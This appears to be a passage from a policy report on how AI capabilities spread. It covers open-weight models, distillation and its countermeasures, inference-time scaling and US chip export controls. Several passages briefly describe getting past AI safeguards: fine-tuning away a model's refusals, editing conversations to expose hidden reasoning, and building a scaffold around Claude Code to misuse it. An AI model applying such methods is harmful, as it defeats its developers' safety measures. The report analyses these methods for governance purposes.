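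Fine-tuning removes safeguards in the same way. A model learns to refuse dangerous requests through training, and further training can undo that. The House committees estimate that removing the safeguards from a recent Zhipu model costs a few thousand dollars in compute. The developer also can't monitor what people ask a model running on a private machine. The committees cite public reports that an attacker who broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

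In August 2026, 60% of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), a column for the legal publication Lawfare, reports this figure from the committees' findings. The figure excludes companies that run downloaded models on their own machines, so it doesn't capture all use. Price is a large part of these models' appeal, because American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Uren finds the committees vague about the specific security risks of Chinese models, but he shares their worry that American firms will keep choosing them for lack of a good domestic alternative.

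A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 terabyte, all of which should fit in the chips' fast memory if the model is to answer quickly. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the model needs at least 13 of them, and two standard eight-chip servers are a practical choice. At the 2022 price of $34,000 a chip, those 16 chips would cost about $544,000. Nvidia's newer B300 has 288 gigabytes, so a single eight-chip server can hold the model with room to spare. The Business Times reported that a B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in late November, or about $58 an hour for eight. The largest consumer graphics cards of 2025 had 32 gigabytes, so the model would need more than thirty of them, though storing its parameters less precisely would reduce that number, with some loss of quality.

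A business, a university or a criminal group can afford such a server. It draws perhaps 15 kilowatts, far too little for a satellite to detect. Once a model is released, concentrated compute no longer limits who can have it, but serving millions of users or running thousands of copies at once still takes a great many chips.

### How far open models trail closed ones

A closed model's owner can control access to its abilities roughly until an open-weight model matches them. Epoch AI put the lag between the two models at four months in May 2026. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated four to seven months for cyber tasks only. Epoch AI's seven-month average for Chinese models compares countries rather than closed and open-weight models, and covers a longer period.

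In November the House committees wrote that nobody could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind, especially in cybersecurity. Their main example is a Zhipu model that, according to an unnamed American developer, could build complete cyberattack programs about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That gap is within the UK institute's range, so the example is better evidence that Chinese models had reached a dangerous capability after the expected lag than that the lag had shrunk sharply. It also shows that withholding a model gains a company little time if a rival publishes a comparable one.

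These lags are far shorter than the year or more that a developer with a hundredth of the necessary compute would have to wait if it relied on falling training costs alone. The lag could lengthen again. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and leading American models to widen in the near term as access to overseas chips tightens. Any slowdown at the Chinese laboratories would also affect the supply of open weights.

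### Closing off the teacher

A company trying to prevent distillation can rarely distinguish it from ordinary use by looking at a single request. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at one narrow skill, or many accounts that share payment details and timing. It has tightened checks on the educational, research and start-up programmes that resellers most often exploited. When it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require customers to prove their identity and ban those who don't.

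Other defences make the answers less useful for training. Claude summarises its reasoning instead of displaying it in full. Since 31 August 2026, Anthropic has stopped new accounts on several models from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping Claude's hidden reasoning, because distillers had used such edits to expose it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the change affects legitimate software, including programs that shorten long conversations, and that the temporary workaround can use many more tokens. When a request to its Fable model looks like distillation, Anthropic passes it to a weaker model, according to company statements quoted in a critical post, *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*.

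Just Security's article describes reseller networks that replaced banned accounts within hours, and one that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Zhipu's switch from Fable to models with weaker safeguards shows that one company's defences can push a distiller towards another's products. As with chips, denying access works only if every supplier of a good enough model refuses. Anthropic reports no distillation attempts on its Mythos models, which it has never offered to the general public, but withholding a model this way also denies it to ordinary customers.

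This is one reason companies have begun to share data. Anthropic gives technical indicators of distillation campaigns to other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House backed such cooperation in a memorandum of 23 April 2026, in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns. RTTNews' *Concerns Raised Over AI Model Theft Campaigns Linked To China* reported that the government would share intelligence with American companies, help develop good practices for detecting distillation and look for ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

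The AI Cyber Defense Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology 180 days to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them, according to The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern*. The definition matters because ordinary customers also save and reuse models' answers. PixelMind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models* describes another bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act from Republican representative Bill Huizenga, which aims to punish foreign entities that extract capabilities from American models. The House committees also want a national open-weight programme whose developers could lawfully train on the outputs of leading American models.

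### Whether to sanction the companies

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions were "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounts to theft. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, the government had not put any company on the Entity List for such distillation by 15 October. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that American suppliers need a licence to deal with.

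Just Security's article proposes raising the pressure in three stages. The government would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. If they continued, a presidential order would bar American cloud companies from renting them compute for AI training and allow sanctions on the people and resellers involved. Full financial sanctions on the companies would follow only if that failed. The article argues for moving slowly because each step gives the companies a reason to stop, and because sudden sanctions could provoke China into restricting exports of rare earths, which American industry can't easily replace.

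The first stage looks weak on its own. Zhipu was put on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and Anthropic alleges that Zhipu ran a distillation campaign a year and a half after that. The article acknowledges that listed companies can still rent chips abroad or work through new subsidiaries. None of the three stages would remove a model people have already downloaded.

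Fedasiuk would punish the fraud but allow distillation itself. He argues that a ban on distillation is unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn answers into training data, and American developers distil other companies' models too. A ban that did work would protect two or three leading companies and harm everyone who builds on their products. Violations would also be easier to prove under his approach, because investigators can trace false identities and stolen payment cards, while nobody outside a laboratory can easily show how much a student model gained from its teacher. His approach would not cover a laboratory that buys transcripts from a reseller without opening a fake account itself, as SenseTime allegedly did. To close that gap, the government would have to pursue the resellers, which the second stage of Just Security's plan would allow.

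## How inference-time scaling moves capability out of training

A company that has a finished model, whether it trained, distilled or downloaded it, can use inference-time scaling to improve the results further.

### Longer reasoning, more attempts and more agents

The simplest method is to let a reasoning model write more intermediate steps before it answers, so it can check its work and abandon a bad approach. A user can also run the model on the same problem many times, then take the most common answer or score all the answers and keep the best. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls longer reasoning sequential scaling and repeated attempts parallel scaling.

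Repeated attempts can make a rare success likely. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The user benefits only if there is a way to identify the correct attempt, such as a test that a working program must pass.

Software can also divide a large job among several copies of a model working as agents, which use tools and take actions by themselves. In a search for security flaws, each agent might examine a different part of a program.

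These methods helped earlier language models less, because their attempts were often too poor to be worth repeating. Better pre-training and reinforcement learning changed that. Accuracy now tends to rise by about the same amount each time the user multiplies the inference compute by ten.

### Trading training compute for inference

The Oxford philosopher Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for how much training compute inference can replace. Earlier studies had found that ten times more inference often improves performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training. Ord takes a value in between, which amounts to this formula:

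E = F × m^0.7

F is the FLOP used in pre-training, m is the factor by which inference per task rises, and E is the pre-training compute that would have given similar performance. In Ord's example, a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and then multiplies its inference by 10,000, so E is 10^24 × 10^2.8, or about 6 × 10^26, which he rounds to 10^27. The range in the earlier studies gives an E between 10^26 and 10^28. A legal duty that starts at 10^25 training FLOP would not apply to this model.

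The extra compute this trade requires depends on how many questions the model has to answer. Ord's rough figures for a model like GPT-4 are 10^13 tokens of training data and 1,000 tokens per answer, so after about ten billion answers, answering questions has used more compute than pre-training. Someone with a single important question could use 100,000 times the usual compute on it and still generate only 10^8 tokens, a hundred-thousandth of the training data. A company that did this for every customer's question would multiply almost its entire computing bill.

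With extra inference, a small actor can get much better performance from a modest model on a few tasks, but anyone who wants that performance at scale needs far more chips. If a new ability takes 100 times more inference per task, the developer's existing chips can perform only 1% as many tasks on the day of release. Stolen or downloaded weights also become less valuable, because whoever holds them still has to pay for the inference. However, operators can spread that inference across many smaller data centres, so the largest sites become a less reliable guide to who is running the strongest systems.

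These effects depend on developers spending the extra compute when customers use the model. Developers can also spend it during training, as DeepMind did with the Go program AlphaGo Zero. A neural network suggested moves, and a search procedure that consulted the network thousands of times chose better ones. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search, ran the search again with the improved network, and repeated the cycle. After 40 days the network could play at about the level of a human professional without search, and with search it was far stronger than any human.

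Ord thinks a language model might improve in the same way, by learning from its own slower, better answers, but says it is unclear whether this would work. If it did, the gains would be in the weights, and anyone with a copy would get them without paying for the extra inference. A company could also improve its best model for some time before outsiders knew.

Ord wrote when employees at leading laboratories were reporting disappointing gains from larger pre-training runs. Developers have since kept increasing both training and inference compute, so neither of his scenarios has occurred in its pure form.

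### What the extra compute buys

Ord's main reservation was that many techniques reach a plateau, after which more inference adds nothing. At the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues looked for these plateaus in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets than usual on five difficult tests, and let them submit answers repeatedly.

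| Test | Usual budget in tokens | Raised budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

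The gains on the first two tests varied between models by almost as much as the average gains, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems. The software results look small partly because the usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same two software tests by about 25%.

In half of the runs, the software told the model whether each submission was correct. Repeated submissions added 25 points on Humanity's Last Exam in those runs, compared with 9 points in the runs without this feedback. Few people with a hard medical or scientific question can check their answers instantly, but an attacker testing a way into a computer system usually finds out at once whether it works.

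Performance on hacking tasks was also the furthest from levelling off as token budgets grew. All ten models that AISI tested on 71 short hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens per task. AISI also estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on these challenges, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. According to AISI, an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on a week's work. One simulated attack on a network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

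Extra compute does not always make up for a model's weaknesses. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tracked AI agents as they improved other models through further training. On school-level mathematics, the agents made about 90% of their progress in the first half of their token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On harder tasks, an agent that began with the wrong strategy used more tokens to refine it and rarely found a better one. McFadyen and colleagues found that the two oldest models they tested generally levelled off earlier on advanced mathematics than the newer ones.

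These results are evidence against using a fixed exchange rate such as Ord's 0.7 for very large increases in inference. Models that already have more ability seem to gain more from extra inference, so a weak model probably can't move up several classes on inference alone. Smaller gains are well documented. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a technique that raised Qwen3-4B, a very small open-weight model, to the level of OpenAI's o3-mini. They also cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

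### Better systems around the same model

Goemans and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind and the rest at the Centre for the Governance of AI, treat inference as one of several "non-model gains", improvements that need no new base model. Another is the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, stores its notes and divides up its work. Google's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to misuse it.

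A scaffold consists of code and instructions. Building a good one takes skill and some inference compute for testing, but anyone can copy it once its design is public. Private assets, such as classified data or a restricted testing range, are harder to copy. A government could combine them with a model, though the model's developer could not have used them in its own safety tests. Goemans and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have.

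Inference-time scaling weakens the common practice of testing a model for dangerous abilities before release and deciding then what protection it needs. The base model may still set the limit, because the most impressive scaffolds run on models at or near the frontier, and AISI found that newer models gain more from extra compute. But Goemans and colleagues argue that more people can cause serious harm as the capability available to everyone rises, even if the best models keep their lead. Both can be true, just as falling training costs can help followers reach an old capability without closing the gap. They want testers to estimate what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than search for its absolute limit.

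### Sixteen chips and ten thousand

Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the operating figures DeepSeek published for one day in February 2025. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models ran on an average of 1,814 H800 chips, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. They processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, at about 21 tokens a second in each conversation. That is roughly 430 million tokens per chip per day and 51 simultaneous conversations per chip.

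The table applies these rates to two fleets that run all week on the same mix of reading and writing. It assumes 16 chips per full copy of the weights and uses DeepSeek's rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

| | 16 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies of the weights | 1 | 625 |
| Tasks in progress at once | about 800 | about 510,000 |
| Tokens in a week | 48 billion | 30 trillion |
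| Attempts at 500,000 tokens each | 96,000 | 60 million |
| Attempts at 50 million tokens each | 960 | 600,000 |
| Attempts at 1 billion tokens each | 48 | 30,000 |
| Rent for the week | $5,400 | $3.4 million |

One loaded copy of the weights can work on hundreds of tasks at once, so even the small fleet behaves like a sizeable team. The fleet could make 960 attempts a week, for under $6 each, at the budget where AISI measured a 14-hour horizon. AISI's figure comes from newer and stronger models, so R1 would fail far more often, but a criminal group may need only a few successes. Speed is a tighter limit than cost. At 21 tokens a second with this mix, a single agent would take about six days to process 50 million tokens, and a billion-token job could finish within the week only if about 17 agents could share it. Agents that mostly reread earlier work would go faster.

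The large fleet can do 625 times as much, which matters to anyone who wants to serve a country's businesses, search all of its software for flaws or run a large research programme. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* compares the tokens the company's models process in a day with what a person reads, writes and thinks in the same time. Counting only tasks that AI can already do, it estimates the equivalent of about 7 million workers, far more than any small owner of chips could run.

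The example probably overstates what a small fleet can do, because DeepSeek reached its efficiency by spreading each model over many servers. Output also depends on chip quality. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) measured 22,300 output tokens a second per eight-chip server on a cluster of 96 H100s. On the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules, LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports 5,700. The tests used inputs of different lengths, which may explain part of the gap, but an owner of H20s still needs several times as many chips for the same work. Denying a rival good chips can therefore limit how much it does with a model it already has.

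### Which controls on inference are usable now

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI at the point of use and checks documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon to see which of these measures already had a working technical basis.

| Ansari's rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies already use the technology | 15 | Counting tokens per request, tracing requests to an account, rate limits, output filters, cutting off a customer |
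| Two to three years away | 2 | Secure hardware that certifies which model ran |
| Five to ten years away | 2 | Cryptographic proof that a given model produced an answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the power used by each request |

The 15 in the top row are less ready than rated. Companies built most of them for billing, security and preventing abuse, so a regulator who relied on them would usually be trusting the company's own records. One of them, reporting capability tests, in practice means that developers publish their own results. The ratings are also largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven and agreed on five.

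Ansari then rates 13 of the 20 measures as adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable one and three against a highly capable one. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, because almost all of them depend on an honest operator.

Existing tools such as rate limits are far from controlling inference-time scaling. Ansari lists Anthropic's limits as 30,000 input tokens a minute for its lowest paid tier and up to 10 million for a high one. If every token counted as input, a customer on the lowest tier could finish a 50-million-token attempt in about 28 hours, and one on the high tier could do so in five minutes. Such limits restrict how many attempts a customer makes but hardly affect how much compute each one uses.

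Goemans and colleagues doubt that cloud companies could spot misuse from unusual patterns of compute use alone, because it might not stand out from ordinary heavy use. They see more promise in combining signals. If an automated filter flagged a request as possibly dangerous and the same account's compute use jumped, the provider could inspect the relevant logs, unless it had already verified that the customer had a legitimate reason. It is unresolved whether privacy law and commercial contracts would allow this on a large scale.

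For models that run on a company's servers, a government could now require account tracing, output filters and a procedure for cutting off customers, which would probably stop many unsophisticated users. Providers that host open-weight models could apply the same measures. A filter that the provider runs separately from the model can keep working even after fine-tuning has removed the model's own safeguards. These measures don't affect someone who runs downloaded weights on a private server, and for that case Ansari falls back on controls over chips.

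## Export controls on AI chips

Someone who runs downloaded weights on a private server doesn't need permission from the model's developer, but still has to get chips. The United States restricts that supply through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that decides which American goods and technologies need an export licence.

### How a control works

BIS lists controlled items by their technical properties. For AI chips the main one is total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. Counting bits puts chips on a common scale, because a chip usually processes 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Manufacturers can design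 chips to fit under published limits. Nvidia built the H800 to fit under the limits of October 2022 and, after BIS tightened them a year later, the H20 to fit under the new ones.

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination and the buyer. BIS then judges each application under a stated policy. It refuses nearly all applications subject to a presumption of denial, and may approve or refuse those it reviews case by case.

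Most AI chips are made in Taiwan and may never pass through the United States. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covers them with the foreign direct product rule, which extends American licensing to foreign-made goods if American technology or software was used to make the goods or major equipment in the factory. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes how the rule was applied to the German company Bosch. Two of its German subsidiaries made sensors and car software for Huawei in plants that relied on such equipment, and Bosch paid a penalty of about $36 million.

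A Chinese company could also design its own chip and pay a foreign factory to make it. Since January 2025, BIS has told factories to presume that an advanced processor from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip. In November 2026, the agency narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption. Samsung and TSMC then halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences, according to a Financial Times report cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

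The controls on chipmaking equipment target China's ability to replace the chips it can't buy. In December 2024, the United States added two more foreign-product rules and a control on high-bandwidth memory. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs summarises the aims of these changes as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. Without equipment controls, a ban on chip sales would give Chinese manufacturers a protected market and leave them free to supply it.

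### From October 2022 to November 2026

The October 2022 controls applied mainly to shipments into China. The following year's revision also covered companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they operated. BIS (2023) justified the revision by the need to slow China's military modernisation.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further. It sorted the world into three groups. Close allies would need no licence, most other countries could expect approval, and China and similar destinations could expect refusal. It also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. This was an attempt to control files in the same way as machines, but a licence requirement binds a model's owner and does not stop theft. The rule left out published weights, which anyone could already copy.

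Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the new administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2025). The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS formally removed most of it, including the control on weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). No one ever had to apply for a licence to export a model under the rule, so there is no record of how such a control works in practice.

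In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, with the US government collecting a 25% fee. The H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as the H100 but has more and faster memory. Trump argued that the sales would reduce demand for Chinese chips, Virginia Business reported. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, if the seller met several conditions.

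- Sales must not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them.
- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to users in the United States.
- The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the application must name remote users with links to China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment.

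The bandwidth limit matters because a chip has to read a model's parameters from memory as it produces each token. A limit on TPP alone would not cover a chip that is slow at training but good at inference.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China. A Chinese firm could therefore apply on better terms for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia. Many exporters were unsure whether they needed a licence to supply the Malaysian one, since the AI Diffusion Rule, which nobody was enforcing, had absorbed the older requirement. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that they did. It also allowed data-centre operators to keep using chips they already had "until further notice".

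The November 2026 rule extended licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, in addition to about 40 countries already covered, with an exception for American-owned buyers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the four Asian countries had become top-ten importers of AI chips as demand in China collapsed. The rule also restricts data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

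### Where China's chips come from

Chinese companies can get AI chips through licensed purchases, smuggling or domestic makers. The available figures use different units and vary in quality.

| Chips | Quantity | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| H200 and AMD MI325X chips that sellers asked to export, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| Chips that the Commerce Department approved from those requests | 879,000 | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
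| H200s that had reached China by mid-July 2026 | "very few" | A senior Commerce official |
| Smuggled chips, to the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, median 660,000 | Epoch AI |
| Huawei AI chips shipped in China, first half of 2026 | 572,000 | Townhall, which gives no source |

The first two figures come from licensing records that the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, released in November, as reported in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. About 31% of the approved chips were for four companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies: Tencent (150,000), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and BYD (4,000). The Commerce Department said its licensing followed the January rule.

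If sellers had delivered all the H200s intended for China, the chips would have roughly matched the million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that hardly any had arrived, Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. By then, part of the obstacle was that China required its own import licences. ByteDance and Tencent received a limited number of H200s in August, on condition that most of their allowance stayed outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia later stopped shipping H200s to China.

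The Huawei figure comes from Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman who opposes new controls. He puts shipments a year earlier at more than 300,000, which would mean growth of up to 90%. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of AI chips sold worldwide doubles every nine months, or grows about 150% a year, so Huawei would have lost ground unless its chips also became about a third faster. Epoch AI's forecast of Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's also suggests that Huawei is losing ground.

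### Denying a fixed capability

Supporters have defended chip controls on the grounds that they keep China from reaching a particular dangerous capability, keep American developers ahead, and limit how many AI systems China can run.

Export controls can deny a rival a particular capability only if they keep it below the number of chips that capability needs, and that number is small compared with smuggling estimates. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that on average. Over 90 days, each chip would then contribute about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 32,000 chips. The lowest smuggling estimate is nine times that many, and the median is about twenty times. If better algorithms cut the computation needed by two-thirds each year, the same result would need about 3,600 chips two years later.

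Smuggled chips arrive in small lots and different models, and belong to many owners, so nobody could simply pool them into twenty clusters. A laboratory buying 32,000 chips through front companies would face long delays and high prices. But it would need only about a twentieth of the median estimate of smuggled chips, and Chinese companies also have the chips they bought legally.

Chinese models lag American ones by seven months on average. Unless Chinese developers would otherwise have been in the lead, chip controls can't have delayed any given capability by much more than that, and other American advantages, such as larger budgets, probably explain part of the lag. The controls may have delayed the capabilities that Chinese laboratories had reached by late 2026, but they did not keep them out of China permanently.

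### Keeping a relative lead

In the January 2026 rule, BIS says it wants to ensure that the recipient country's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. To that end, the rule caps H200 shipments to China at 50% of the number shipped to American users. If American users had received two million H200s, sellers could send China up to one million. American companies also buy newer chips, which the cap doesn't count, so China's share of total compute would stay well below a third. But the cap rises with every H200 shipped in the United States, so it only loosely limits sales of this older chip.

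Chinese developers have described a chip shortage for years. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its late 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributes the model's narrower general knowledge to having less training compute than the leading closed models. Companies may make such statements as an excuse or to argue for lifting the controls, but they gain little by advertising a weakness in their own products. The 3.4 million chips requested in the licence applications are also evidence of unmet demand, although applicants who expect cuts tend to ask for more than they need.

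Training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve sixfold, so effective compute grows roughly thirtyfold a year. At that rate, a seven-month lag behind American developers corresponds to a gap in effective compute of 30^(7/12), or about seven times. The American share of the world's AI compute is also about seven times China's. The match may be partly luck, since the lag depends on how much compute one laboratory can use, but it suggests that the difference in hardware is large enough to account for the lag.

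The same arithmetic applies to a change in China's chip supply. Chinese companies had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, counting the median estimate of smuggled chips. Adding the 879,000 approved chips would have multiplied that by about 1.5 and shortened the lag by ln(1.5)/ln(30) of a year, or about six weeks. If progress were ninefold a year instead of 30-fold, the lag would have shortened by a little over two months. This crude calculation assumes that every developer's share rises equally and that the extra chips go into training, but the effect is much smaller than the language on either side of the debate suggests. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the committee in January that selling H200s would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales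 to China* (2026).

### Limiting how many copies a rival can run

Pottinger's warning makes more sense if the concern is how much AI China can use. Fifty per cent more chips might shorten the lag by only six weeks, but would let Chinese companies and agencies run about 50% more copies of whatever models they had. DeepSeek reported about 51 simultaneous conversations per chip on its own servers. At that rate, the approved chips could have handled some 45 million at once.

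In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers took up most of his team's resources, while OpenAI could devote a great deal of compute to research. A company short of compute has to choose between running its current model and training the next one, so limiting how many copies it can run also slows development. The November rule tightened this constraint further. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Moonshot cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia B300 chips. At the late-November rental price of $7.19 an hour, $150 million would have paid for about 2,400 chips for a year, or more with a bulk discount.

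If export controls leave China short of AI chips, its government can give the armed forces or intelligence services first claim on the chips in the country, and ordinary businesses would run short first. A few thousand chips would support a lot of hacking or analysis of intercepted messages. The controls therefore restrict China's economy and commercial laboratories more reliably than its most sensitive military projects, unless those projects need AI on a very large scale.

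### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

The former congressman writing in Townhall bases his case on a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles after reports that American companies may have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts and marketing them as free of American export rules, and the American industry lost business. He expects that customers who cannot rely on a supply of American chips will likewise build on Huawei's hardware, write their software for it and become hard to win back, while American companies lose the revenue that pays for research.

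There is evidence that controls move business abroad. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip equipment, shifted assembly and testing to South Korea to keep a customer that BIS had added to the Entity List. BIS ruled that the machines still needed American licences, and the company agreed to pay about $252 million, the second-highest penalty in the agency's history.

Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing wants its own chip industry whatever Washington does, and the events of 2026 support them. When the United States offered H200s, China restricted their import, which it presumably would not have done if it had been buying Huawei chips only because it had no choice. But it could also be true, as critics can answer, that four years of controls taught Beijing not to depend on American suppliers, and that a few months of looser rules were never going to undo this.

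The practical disagreement is over whether demand or manufacturing now limits Huawei's output. If demand is the limit, selling H200s to China weakens Huawei by taking its customers, as Trump argued. If manufacturing is the limit, Chinese companies will buy the H200s as well as every chip Huawei can make, so the sales add to China's compute without slowing Huawei. Epoch AI's estimates favour the manufacturing explanation because they show that Huawei's output depends heavily on access to foreign memory. The applications for 3.4 million chips, far more than Huawei could supply, also favour it. In the longer run, however, guaranteed customers help a manufacturer invest and learn, which is the best argument for the critics' view.

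The satellite case also differs from chips because other countries could make satellite parts without American help. Only ASML makes the machines for the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has gone along with the controls. Equipment controls thus keep a ban on chip sales from defeating itself, and they depend on allies whose companies have a lot to lose. China will provide about 20% of ASML's revenue in 2026, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Bloomberg, early December).

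### Enforcement and location checks

An export licence takes effect when a chip is sold, but the chip then works for years. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls assume someone can check who is using a chip after the sale, notice when it moves through a third country and stop a buyer from combining many weaker chips, but the controls themselves provide no way to do these things.

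BIS has been most successful against large companies with records to examine, such as Bosch and Applied Materials. Another was Cadence, a design-software company that admitted supplying a customer that was an alias for a Chinese military university and paid combined penalties of $140 million. Bosch had reported itself, but a smuggler who sets up a company to place one order has no reason to do so, and may have closed the company before an investigator arrives.

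Enforcement against intermediaries can be slow. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China. According to New York Times reporting summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Commerce agents investigated the company for months over suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, the department put Megaspeed and six other companies from the region on the Entity List. The listing restricts new sales to them, but it does not establish that the allegations are true or recover any chips.

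BIS received an extra $44 million to enforce the controls in 2026 and asked for another $215 million for 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team. But politics can weaken enforcement. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed ones, which would have made it harder to evade a listing by founding a subsidiary. Within two months it suspended the change for a year because of trade talks with China.

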